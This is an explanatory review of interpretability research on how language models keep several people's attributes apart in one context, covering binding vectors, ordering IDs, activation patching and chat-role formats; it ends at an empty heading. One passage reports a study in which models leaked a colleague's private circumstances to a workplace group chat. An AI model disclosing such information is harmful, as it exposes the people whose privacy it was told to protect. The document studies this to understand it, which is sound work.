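# How language models keep several people's attributes apart in one context

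## The problem of keeping people apart in a text

Large language models often work on text that mentions several people, such as a novel, an email thread or a meeting transcript. To answer a question about such a text, a model has to attach each trait, statement and preference to the right person. Researchers call this *binding*. They call the person or thing an *entity* and whatever belongs to it an *attribute*. For example, a model that reads that Alice is a nurse and Bob is a teacher should bind "nurse" to Alice and "teacher" to Bob.

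Psychologists used the term "binding" before computer scientists did. People who look at a red square and a blue circle see two objects, each with its own colour. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) contrast this with seeing an unsorted mix of all four features. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied the same problem in language models in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They write that it arises whenever a model has to reason about two or more things of the same kind, so there is little to mix up in a text about one person.

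### A dinner in a group chat

Suppose that Dana, Marcus and Priya are planning a dinner in a group chat that includes an AI assistant. Dana writes, "I'm allergic to peanuts." Marcus writes, "I'm driving, and my brother is allergic to shellfish." Priya writes, "I'll book the table," and asks the assistant to suggest a menu. Someone then puts four questions to the assistant:

1. What is Dana allergic to? (Peanuts.)
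2. Does Marcus have an allergy? (Nobody has mentioned one.)
3. Who told the group about the shellfish allergy? (Marcus.)
4. Who is going to book the table? (Priya.)

People answer these questions easily, but each answer requires knowing whom a fact or word refers to. The chat mentions two allergies, and only one is Dana's. The shellfish allergy appears in Marcus's message, right after a fact about Marcus, but the person who has it is an unnamed man who isn't in the chat. The word "I" refers to a different person in each message, and in the assistant's reply it will refer to the assistant.

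A *binding error* is an answer that gives one person an attribute the context gives to another. Suppose the context mentions Dana and says that Marcus is driving and his brother is allergic to shellfish. "Dana is allergic to shellfish" and "Marcus is allergic to shellfish" are then both binding errors. The error about Marcus could come from *merging*, which means treating two people as one and pooling their attributes. A model that has merged Marcus with his brother should also answer that the brother is driving. To distinguish merging from an isolated error, a tester has to ask about several attributes of both people.

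In an *ownership error*, the model attributes another party's instruction, role or words to itself, or its own to another party. For example, if Priya promised to book the table and the assistant later apologises for not having booked it, the assistant has attributed Priya's promise to itself.

Answering who reported the shellfish allergy requires distinguishing the *source* of a statement, the person who made it, from its *subject*, the person it is about. Dana is both the source and the subject of the statement about the peanut allergy. Marcus is the source of the statement about the shellfish allergy, and his brother is its subject. *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a memory system for group conversations, stores the source and subject in separate fields of every record. The paper gives the example "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", where Alice is the source and Bob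 is the subject, which the paper calls the owner. A system with only one field for a person would have to file that sentence under Alice or Bob, and would lose either who holds the belief or whom it concerns.

### Facts in the text and facts from training

Training sets a model's *weights*, a very large collection of numbers that stays fixed while people use the model. The weights store general knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France, but they cannot store Dana's allergy, because it first appears in the chat.

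In an example from Feng and Steinhardt, a short passage says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. The model's weights store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the passage links Bob to Thailand. If the passage had swapped the two countries, the correct answer would be Paris. Because the weights are the same in both cases, the link between Bob and Thailand must be somewhere in the numbers the model computes as it reads, which researchers call *activations*.

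A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The model's layers then update each vector in turn. Qwen3-32B, the model that Bogdan and Lindsey mainly studied, has 64 layers. A token's vector, as it passes from layer to layer, is called the *residual stream*.

Tokens get information from one another through *attention*. At each layer, the model computes three further vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then mixes in their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. This is how information from the word "peanuts" near the beginning of the dinner chat can reach a question at the end.

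In the models discussed here, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Dana's name comes before "peanuts", so the activations at her name cannot contain the allergy. The activations at "peanuts" can contain something about Dana. They might hold her name, or a more abstract tag that also appears at her name, so that the model can match the two at a later token. Experimenters have found such tags and call them binding vectors.

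The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so models store them in a *key-value cache*. The Hugging Face documentation page *Cache strategies* describes the cache as a way to avoid repeating computations for every new token. Raschka's *kv cache* works through the prompt "Time flies". Once the model has chosen "fast" as the next word, it computes a query, key and value for that word alone, and the query attends to the stored pairs for "Time flies" as well as the new pair. A later token can therefore access Dana's message only through these stored keys and values. If the link between Dana and peanuts cannot be recovered from them, the model cannot reprocess the message to find it.

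### How chat formats mark speakers

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with special markers that show where each turn begins. One marker opens a user's turn, another opens the assistant's turn, and there is usually a third for instructions from the application's developer. These markers name roles but do not normally name people. The developer documentation of late 2026 confirms this, with one partial exception.

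According to *Create a Message*, Anthropic's reference page for developers who build on Claude, the company trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns. A user message has two fields, role and content, and the interface combines consecutive user messages into one turn. If an application passed on the three dinner messages without adding names, Claude would receive one user turn in which a single "I" is allergic to peanuts, is driving, has a brother and will book the table. Developers can attach a user identifier, but it covers the whole request. Anthropic says the identifier is meant to help detect abuse and tells developers not to put a name in it.

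Google's format is similar. In Google Cloud's *Content* reference, a message's role must be either "user" or "model", and it defaults to "user" if left empty. In the newer of OpenAI's two interfaces, documented in *Create a model response*, the basic input message has a role (user, assistant, system or developer) but no name field. OpenAI's older interface is the exception because it has an optional name field, which is meant to help the model tell apart participants who share a role. On that interface's reference page, *Create chat completion*, OpenAI advises developers with new projects to try the newer one.

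On OpenAI's forum, Ignatiev asked in *Clarification on missing name field in Responses API* how to handle several users in one conversation now that the name field was gone. A reply suggested typing the sender's name at the start of each message, but warned that the model will not treat this prefix as fully reliable, since a user could have typed it. The warning is fair, because the format does not prevent Marcus from starting a line of his own message with "Priya:".

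In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models through interfaces that had no separate roles for different end users. They put everyone's messages into the single user role and marked the speakers in the text with the word "says", a colon after the name, or XML tags. They also argue that models lack an explicit representation of who is who because the usual training data represent every instruction with one user role. They infer this from the format of the data, and it would take experiments on models' activations to find out whether models build such a representation anyway.

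The assistant role marker does not reliably show who wrote a turn either. By default, a developer sends Claude the whole conversation with every request, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* notes that the earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. The context can therefore contain text under the model's own role that the model never produced, which makes ownership errors harder to judge.

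### Failures that resemble binding errors

A model can bind each attribute to the right person and still answer wrongly because it lacks a fact. For example, a text might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. If the model places Bob in Phuket, it has linked him to the right country but got the capital wrong, whereas if it places him in Paris, it has given him Alice's country. The content of the mistake is the best clue to its cause, since a binding error assigns one person something that is true of another person in the text. The clue is not conclusive, because a model that wrongly says Priya has a peanut allergy may have taken it from Dana, who has one, or guessed a common allergy.

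A model can also misjudge whom a speaker is addressing. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) tested three models on 40 conversations in which two invented people share a virtual room with an AI agent, which must decide at each turn whether to answer or stay silent. One model, nemotron3, answered 61.9% of the remarks that were clearly meant for the other person, including some that used that person's name. The model could have made this mistake even if it knew who was speaking and who was named.

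On another 320 turns, the wording fitted either listener, and the researchers tested prompts with and without a line saying where each person was facing. For qwen3.6, adding that line raised accuracy from 56.0% to 99.5% when the speaker faced the intended listener, and lowered it from 55.0% to 9.2% when the speaker faced the other person. Since the wording gave no clue to the intended listener, choosing the person the speaker faced was a reasonable guess, even when it was wrong. The result shows that the model relies heavily on that cue, which has little to do with keeping two people's attributes apart.

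In the remaining failure, a model attributes a fact correctly but reveals it to the wrong person. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) had models act as one employee's assistant in a workplace group chat, with notes on that employee's private circumstances. In one comparison, they gave each model the same material twice, saying once that a single colleague would see the reply and once that the whole group would. Both prompts specified who should not learn the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.22% of the one-to-one cases and 26.71% of the group cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.88% and 23.46%. Of the seven models, only Llama 3.1 8B leaked slightly less in the group cases.

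An assistant that tells the whole team about an illness, and names the right employee, has made no binding error about the illness. But the leak may still involve another binding error. Ruzzetti and colleagues put the increase down to the burden of tracking which participants know a fact and which should not, and "already knows about the illness" is also an attribute that a model has to bind to the right colleague. A leak rate alone does not show whether the model lost track of who knew or kept track and disclosed the illness anyway.

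### Probes, interventions and behavioural tests

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as a person's allergy, from a model's activations at a chosen token. Its accuracy measures whether the information can be read from those activations, not whether the model uses it. For example, Bogdan and Lindsey found copies of a person's trait that their probe could read but that the model did not appear to use when answering direct questions.

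In an *intervention*, researchers change activations inside the model and see how its answer changes. To *patch* the dinner chat, for instance, they would run the model on a second version in which Dana is allergic to eggs, copy the activations at "eggs" over those at "peanuts" in the original, and ask about Dana again. An intervention measures causal influence, so a switch from peanuts to eggs would mean that the answer depends on the activations at that token.

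A *behavioural test* scores a model's answers without examining its internals. For example, one could ask the model the four dinner questions about thousands of chats with different names, allergies and numbers of guests. The score measures how often the model matches people with the right attributes under those conditions, but many different mechanisms could produce a high score.

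## Intervention experiments with two or three people

The idea of binding vectors comes from Feng and Steinhardt, who worked mainly with the passage about Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They made 100 versions of it with random names and countries, and asked about both people in each. Each prompt ended with the beginning of an answer, such as "Bob lives in the city of", so the model only had to supply the next word. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b, which Meta released in 2023.

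### The proposed mechanism

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each person and the matching country a shared tag, which they call a binding ID. It works like a cloakroom ticket, where the number on the coat matches the number in the owner's hand but describes neither of them. The proposal has four steps:

1. The model forms one tag for the first pair, Alice and France, and another for the second pair, Bob and Thailand. The tags do not depend on the names or countries, so Carol and Italy would get the same tag as Alice and France if they came first.
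2. At each name, the activations store the name and its tag.
3. At each country, the activations store the country and its tag.
4. When a question asks about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. It finds Thailand and answers "Bangkok".

A model could do the task in other ways, such as storing Alice's name at "France" or looking for the country closest to the name in the text. Feng and Steinhardt therefore derived two predictions from their proposal and tested each with a swap.

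### Swapping words and swapping positions

The first prediction is *factorizability*. If the activations at "France" contain only the country and a tag, replacing the country should not disturb the link to Alice. Suppose a second passage begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. Feng and Steinhardt's test amounts to copying the activations at "Italy" over those at "France". Italy is also in the first pair of its passage, so it has the same tag as France, and the model should now place Alice in Rome.

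As predicted, the model gave the new country's capital a high probability for the first person and still answered correctly about the second. If the activations at "Italy" had held Carol's name instead of a tag, they would not have matched Alice. When the researchers copied only the name, the model assigned the first person's country to the new person. When they replaced both name and country, it paired the new name with the new country. When asked about the original first person, whose name was no longer in the activations, it spread its probability about evenly over the possible answers.

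During these swaps, the researchers held the activations at later tokens fixed. Otherwise, a change at "France" would have altered the activations at "Bob" and "Thailand", which come after it. The experiments therefore test how the model stores the links after reading the passage, not how it builds them.

The second prediction is *position independence*. If a model matches tags, its answers should not depend on where in the text the tagged activations sit. LLaMA models add position information separately at every layer, when they compute attention, so researchers can change an activation's apparent position without changing anything else about it. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the apparent positions of the two names in small steps until they had swapped, then did the same with the two countries. If position alone linked people to countries, the answers should have switched completely.

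Moving the names changed almost nothing. A country became somewhat more probable when it was moved later in the text, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias unrelated to binding and correct for it by subtracting each answer's median score before picking the highest. The correction seems legitimate, since it uses no information about who lives where. But people who use a model do not apply it, so the bias could still tip a close decision towards whatever appears last in the text.

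### Switching vectors between Alice and Bob

Both swaps moved whole activations around. Feng and Steinhardt next tried to isolate the tag itself. They suggested that a model attaches it by simple addition:

attribute activation = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

entity activation = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Here f_A(a) is a vector for the attribute, such as France, and f_E(e) is a vector for the entity, such as Alice. The *binding vectors* b_A(k) and b_E(k) mark which pair the attribute and entity belong to, with k = 1 for the first pair and k = 2 for the second. The binding vectors for a name and its country can differ, as long as the model can match one to the other.

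The researchers could not observe a binding vector on its own, but they could estimate the difference between two. They averaged the activations at the first country and at the second over 500 samples, then subtracted the first average from the second. Because the countries were random, the parts that represented particular countries roughly cancelled out, which left b_A(2) − b_A(1).

In the example, the activation at "France" starts as f_A(France) + b_A(1), and the one at "Thailand" as f_A(Thailand) + b_A(2). Adding the difference to the first and subtracting it from the second gives:

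France: f_A(France) + b_A(2)

Thailand: f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1)

Alice still has b_E(1), which now matches Thailand, so the model should answer "Bangkok" for Alice and "Paris" for Bob. The text has not changed, and the activations still contain the same names and countries. The table below shows how often the model's answers agreed with the original text, so a score near zero means the model swapped the two people's cities almost every time.

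| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Switch the countries' vectors | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Switch the names' vectors | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Switch both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors, countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors, names | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors, both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The double switch is the most convincing of these results because it restored the correct answers, as it should if the model only checks whether the tags agree. If a single switch worked by damaging the activations, a second one should have done more damage. The random vectors, which were as long as the real differences, had no effect.

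An appendix tests whether a model can reason with a switched link. In one example, Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and Ryan in the capital of Scotland, and the question includes the facts that the person in Paris likes tan and the person in Edinburgh likes rust. To say which colour Elizabeth likes, the model has to go from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to tan. LLaMA-65b answered correctly on 73% of questions about the first person and 79% of those about the second. Switching either the names' or the countries' vectors lowered accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and switching both restored it to 71% and 77%. The model evidently used the switched link in its later reasoning steps.

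Another appendix tests sentences that link three things at once, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts" and "Carol from Japan likes hunting". The model has to tell the two Carols apart by country. It answered every question about such pairs correctly. After a single switch of binding vectors it answered none correctly, and after a double switch it again answered all of them correctly. The model can therefore give two people with the same name different tags, at least when each mention includes something else that distinguishes them.

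### When two binding vectors lie close together

Feng and Steinhardt also tested which vectors can serve as tags. Using the smaller LLaMA-13b, they first removed the difference between the two pairs, so that Alice, France, Bob and Thailand all had the first pair's tag. Accuracy dropped to chance. They then added a new vector to each pair, keeping one fixed and moving the other across a grid whose two directions came from passages about three people.

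When the two vectors were close together, accuracy stayed at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two cities. When they were far apart, accuracy was consistently high, even for combinations unlike any used to build the grid. The model apparently doesn't need particular vectors, as long as it can tell them apart. But the random vectors showed that most directions in activation space don't work. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that binding vectors occupy a limited region, or *subspace*, of the activations, where the distance between two vectors determines how well the model can distinguish them.

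This suggests one way a model could confuse two people. If Alice and Bob had nearly the same binding vector, the activations would still contain both names and both countries, but the model would have no way to match them. It might give either person either country, which would resemble merging. So far this is only a possible mechanism, because the researchers pushed the vectors together themselves and did not examine whether a model's own vectors ever come close enough to cause a mistake.

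A follow-up paper, *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), mapped the subspace more directly in Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The researchers first erased the tags in a two-person passage by moving each pair of binding vectors to its midpoint, after which the model answered at chance. They then searched for directions in which shifting the activations at both a name and a country restored the right answer. Fifty dimensions out of 5,120 were enough. When they swapped only this part of the activations between two names, the model swapped the two people's countries in its answers.

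The fifty dimensions also worked for swaps involving a third person, although the search that found them had used only passages about two people. A similarity score based on these dimensions grouped each name with the right country in a passage about two people, but with three people it did not clearly separate the second from the third. Swaps between those two people still succeeded, so their vectors were far enough apart for the model to distinguish them. Feng and colleagues suspect that the score picks up directions unrelated to binding or misses part of the subspace.

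The same score showed that different expressions for the same person can share a binding vector. In a passage that names Greg and Laura and then mentions "the former" and "the latter", each phrase had the same binding vector as the name it referred to, regardless of the order of the phrases. The vector therefore doesn't just mark the name, though whether it stands for a person is a separate, philosophical question.

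Some sentence structures make binding harder even without any intervention. One test passage says that Alice and Bob are friends, that the latter lives in Germany and that the former lives in France, so the countries appear in the reverse order of the names. When Feng and colleagues used the similarity score to match people with countries, they got both matches right in 44% of cases. Random matching would give 25%, and matching purely by order would give 0%. In 78% of the failures, they matched both countries to the same person.

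The model itself had trouble with a related sentence, "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France". When the researchers asked it for the first and second names in the passage, it tended to answer "Alice" both times. They interpret this as evidence that its internal links are fragile when information comes in an unusual order. This error is closer to a natural confusion between two people than anything in the 2023 experiments, but the researchers did not correct it by moving the vectors apart, so its cause is still a guess.

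In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) carried out such a repair in Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images. They gave it pictures of coloured shapes, each with a caption that described all but one of the shapes, and the model had to describe the remaining one. The model tags objects by their position in the picture. When many objects shared a colour or shape, the tags were weaker and the model made more mistakes. The researchers then replaced the activations at the last token with average activations from pictures whose objects were more distinct and in which the object left out of the caption was in the same place.

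With nine objects, accuracy was 99% for distinct objects and 89% for similar ones, and the replacement raised accuracy on similar objects to 94%. With sixteen objects, accuracy was 79% for distinct objects and 59% for similar ones, and the replacement raised the latter to 70%. The intervention closed about half the gap in both cases, so weak tags probably caused a good part of the errors. These experiments used shapes on a grid, but if the same holds for text, a model should confuse two nurses from Lyon more often than a nurse and a pilot. Assouel and colleagues do not know why shared features weaken the tags.

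### Other tasks and larger models

Binding vectors would be of limited interest if a model used a separate set of tags for every kind of fact. To test whether it does, Feng and Steinhardt took passages about three people and three capitals, erased the binding information, and added vectors they had estimated from a different task. With three people, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.33.

| Task that supplied the vectors | Accuracy on the capitals task |
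|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.88 |
| Capitals, with all names before all countries | 0.87 |
| Foods that people like | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| Short biographies | 0.47 |
| No vectors added | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

Vectors from sentences about coloured shapes worked fairly well for people and cities, which suggests that the model uses much the same tags for both. In the ordinary capitals task, each name shares a sentence with its country, so the tag might only mark the sentence. The alternative version in the second row avoids this by putting everyone into one sentence, in the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", and its vectors transferred almost as well.

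The weak result for biographies is harder to interpret. In that task, the attribute is a description about a sentence long, from which the model has to infer an occupation. Feng and Steinhardt's method assumes that the attribute sits at a single token. In a related test, replacing a name worked, but replacing only the first token of a description did not. The low score may therefore reflect a method that doesn't suit long attributes. Most of what people say about one another takes more than a word, so this leaves a large gap in the evidence.

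Feng and Steinhardt ran the switches on several sizes of LLaMA and of Pythia, a family of open models built for research. The switches worked more reliably in larger models, and the researchers found the mechanism in every model above a certain size. They suggest that a model's internal representations may become more orderly as it grows, contrary to the common expectation that bigger models are harder to interpret. They left the largest LLaMA model out of this comparison because it required too much compute.

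### Direct binding

Models also find solutions other than binding vectors. In another appendix, Feng and Steinhardt describe a multiple-choice task in which the model classifies a film review as positive or negative. The prompt lists the options before the review, for example "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", so the model has to link each letter to its option before the review determines the answer. LLaMA-30b could not do this task, so they used Tulu-13b, an instruction-trained model.

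The researchers prepared a second prompt with the letters swapped, so that A stood for negative and C for positive, and copied activations from it into the first prompt. If the model used tags, the activations at "Negative" should contain the word and the tag of the first option. Both are the same in the two prompts, so copying these activations should change nothing. But copying the activations at the last part of each option word and the space after it was enough to reverse nearly all the answers, so those activations must have contained the letter itself.

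Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*. In the capitals task, it would mean that the activations at "France" included Alice's name directly, without a tag. It isn't clear what leads a model to use one method or the other, and the researchers tested only this one case. They also don't report whether direct binding fails in a different way. It presumably wouldn't fail because two tags were too similar, but it might fail when two people are called Alice.

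### How binding vectors arise in training

Binding vectors must develop during training, since nobody programs a model to use them. To study how this happens, Li and Webb trained small models from scratch in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). Their work builds on *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which found attention mechanisms in Llama3-70B that turn words into abstract variables.

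One part of Li and Webb's study, which is mostly about abstract patterns, tests binding. Each input consists of two pairs and a question, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct answer is "tall". The actual inputs used arbitrary tokens in new combinations, so a model could not succeed by learning that certain words go together.

Feng and Steinhardt had changed the vectors at the names and attributes in the passage. Li and Webb changed them at the final word, where the model has to look up the answer. They averaged the activations there over many questions about the first pair, did the same for the second pair, and swapped the two averages. They measured how often this made the model give the other pair's attribute, which they call the flip rate. In the standard model it was 100%, even for tokens they had not used to calculate the averages.

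They also traced the lookup through the model. Two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) in the first layer retrieved the tag of the person in question, and several later layers together retrieved the attribute. This supports the fourth step of Feng and Steinhardt's proposal, in which the model finds the tag and then the attribute. In inputs this short, however, the tag always matches the pair's position, first or second, so the experiment cannot distinguish an abstract tag from a record of the order.

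The flip rate depended on the variety of the training data. It was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and at or near 100% with all the larger vocabularies. Li and Webb also varied how many tokens could play only one role during training, either as an entity or as an attribute, and reversed these roles in testing. The flip rate was 100% when every token could play both roles and 44% when every token had a fixed role. The lower rate comes from inputs that did the equivalent of using names as adjectives. People rarely do that, so this rate may not apply to a large model processing ordinary English, even though "Alice" is nearly always a name there and "friendly" nearly always a description.

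The architecture made no difference to the flip rate. A simpler network without attention also reached 100%, although Li and Webb could not say how it implements the tags. They conclude that varied data drives the development of these mechanisms. One of their results on abstract patterns shows that behavioural tests can mislead. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, models solved new problems accurately, but the flip rate was only 5% because the models had found a statistical shortcut that worked. They developed the abstract mechanism only after much longer training.

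Two other studies support the view that training shapes the method. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues trained a small model on written lists of up to eight coloured shapes. It learned to rely on their positions, which worked perfectly for lists of that length, but its accuracy on longer lists averaged 37.2%. After further training that included images of the shapes, the model relied more on the content of the words, and its accuracy on the longer written lists rose to 69.5%. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), a model learned to trace the values of variables through computer programs. It learned in phases, and its accuracy rose from 56% to 99% in the last one. A partly trained model may therefore bind things quite differently from a fully trained one.

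### Limits of the experiments

The switches between Alice and Bob are strong evidence, but only for a narrow set of texts. Almost all the passages follow a template in which each person gets one short statement. The names are common first names, and each name and country is a single token. A real conversation would include surnames, nicknames and pronouns, and mention the same person many times. To use Feng and Steinhardt's arithmetic, a researcher has to know exactly which token holds the name and which holds the attribute, and this is rarely clear in ordinary text.

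The passages also contain only two or three people. Each additional person needs a vector that the model can distinguish from all the others, and the experiments do not show how many vectors fit in the subspace before some are too close to tell apart. Adding a third person already caused problems for the similarity score in the 2024 study.

These experiments also used old models: LLaMA and Pythia, which date from 2023, and a derivative of Llama 2 in the follow-up. Buzeta and colleagues tested newer models on a list modelled on the capitals task, with sentences such as "James lives in Tokyo". Qwen3-VL models, which can also read images, answered about 98% of questions correctly with 400 people on the list. They probably use more than the tags that Feng and Steinhardt found for two or three people. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models also retrieve facts by their order in a list.

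## Intervention experiments with longer lists and stories

Passages about two people cannot show whether a binding vector is an abstract tag or a record of the order in which the pairs appear. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave models lists of seven pairs, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found that the models encode each pair's position in the list.

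### Order in the list and position in the text

Dai and colleagues took 1,000 such texts and collected the activations at the box's letter in the question. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations for boxes with the same place in the list clustered together, whatever the boxes' letters or contents, and the clusters lay in order along a single direction. They call a box's place along this direction its *ordering ID*.

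To find out whether the model uses the ordering ID, Dai and colleagues shifted the activations for Box Z, the first box, along the direction in equal steps. Box Z contained coffee. After one step the model answered "stone", the second item in the list, and after two it answered "map", the third. Three steps gave "map" again, and the next three gave "string", "watch" and "meat", so the model skipped the coat in fourth place. They explain that each place in the list covers a range of values, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next. Lists of people, such as "the bean is sold by Person Alex", gave similar results.

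This can be reconciled with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving names to new positions in the text barely changed the answers, because order in a list is different from token position. Priya can be the third person to speak in the dinner chat whether her message begins at the 30th token or the 3,000th. Feng and Steinhardt changed only the position information that the model adds during attention, so an ordering ID stored in the activations would have stayed with each name unchanged.

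Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction tracks order or token position by putting filler of various lengths, such as "I will find out that", before the list. The filler moved every box to a later token position but left the order unchanged. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with token position. It also tracked order in texts that mentioned an apple and Box E without relating them. The ordering ID therefore looks like a general numbering of the things in a text, which the model can use for binding even though the ID does not itself record a link.

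It is less clear whether the model counts names or facts. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) used sentences such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact. When a question asked about a person whose name and fact positions differed in this way, the activations at the question's last token were closer to the typical pattern for the fact's position than to the one for the name's position in 99.2% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 96.2% in both Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

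Zhou describes the activation at the end of a question as a sum:

h(C, q) = c_C + a_p + ε

Here c_C depends on the text C, a_p is an "address" for the p-th fact, and ε is a small error. The addresses should be the same for every text. If so, adding a_2 − a_1 to a question about the first fact should make the model answer with the second fact, even in a text with new names. In a list that begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", the model should then say that Petra eats amaranth.

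With four facts per list, these additions produced the intended answer 84.1% of the time in Qwen, 53.9% in Gemma and 36.2% in Llama. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced it. The equation therefore describes Qwen well but leaves much of Llama's behaviour unexplained.

The name in the question still matters, but mainly in the early layers, where the activation reflects which person the question names. In later layers it reflects the fact's place in the list, and near the end it reflects the answer. The model apparently uses the name to find the place, then uses the place to find the answer. Zhou examined OLMo-2-7B, an open model, at successive points in its training and found that after 5 billion tokens its activations still grouped questions by the person named. By 42 billion tokens, they grouped questions by the fact's place in the list.

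If addresses belong to facts, a person with three facts in the text has three addresses, and something else must connect them. Zhou's lists mostly contained one fact per person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts with several facts per person in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. One text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the place names formed a grid. One direction corresponded to the order of the people (Sean, then Jose), and the other to the order of the relations (birthplace, then current home).

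The researchers then asked the model to complete the analogy "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to ...". When they moved the activations at "Berlin" around the grid, the model's score for "Berlin" was highest in the cell for Jose's current home and decreased smoothly with distance from that cell. Disturbing the activations along the grid lowered accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect.

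Sean's birthplace and home therefore share an index, which is closer to a representation of Sean than a separate address for each fact would be. But both facts are in the same sentence, so the index could identify the sentence rather than Sean. A text that returned to Sean after introducing Jose could distinguish these possibilities.

### Three ways to find an answer

Numbering works less well as a list grows. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They used lists of up to 20 groups, where a group is a set of words that belong together, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument. There were ten tasks in all. Two of the models did all ten, and the other seven did two each. The researchers found that the models combine three mechanisms:

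- The *positional mechanism* works out which group the question is about, for instance the second one, and takes the answer from the group in that place.
- The *lexical mechanism* looks for the group that contains the word in the question, such as "Tim", and takes the answer from there.
- The *reflexive mechanism* follows a pointer that leads straight to the answer word.

All three normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers designed pairs of texts in which a patch makes them disagree:

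| | Text | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second text | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. | What does Ann love? | pie |

They ran the model on the second text, copied the last token's activations at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer, and put them into the run on the original text at the same layer. The copied activations should contain three pieces of information from the second text: the answer is in the second group, the question is about Ann, and the answer word is "pie". In the original text, the second group contains jam, Ann loves ale, and "pie" still leads to pie. The model's answer shows which mechanism determined it: "jam" for the positional, "ale" for the lexical and "pie" for the reflexive. If the patch had no effect,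 the model would still answer "tea".

A model needs something like the reflexive mechanism to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?". The name comes before the drink, so the activations at the name cannot contain information about the drink. The activations at "tea" hold a pointer to Tim. The model retrieves this pointer at the word "tea" in the question, then uses it at the last token to retrieve the name.

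A pointer to "pie" and the word "pie" itself would give the same result in this test. The researchers therefore changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which does not appear in the original text. Patching at the usual layer did not make the model output "cod", since the pointer had nothing to point to in the original text. The model did output "cod" when they patched one layer later, after it had retrieved the answer.

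With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence there. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer came last in its group, as in "What does Tim love?", and the reflexive mechanism dominated when it came first, as in "Who loves tea?". Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three mechanisms exactly but came from groups close to the one that position pointed to. The position signal had become vague and favoured a whole stretch of the list.

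Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups i_P, i_L and i_R. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on how far down the list i_P is. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favour exactly one group. The researchers estimated the weights w and the width σ from the model's behaviour under patching, and let the lexical and reflexive weights vary along the list.

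For Gemma-2-2B on the music task, the formula's predictions matched the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. The researchers report this as 95% agreement, but it compares whole probability distributions and doesn't mean that the formula predicted 95% of the answers. A version in which position alone picked exactly one group scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. Replacing the bell curve with a single peak, while keeping the other two mechanisms, lowered the similarity to 0.85.

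*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) supports two of the mechanisms with a different method. Within the queries and keys that attention compares, it separates a signal for order from a signal for the word in the question.

### Which people a model is likely to confuse

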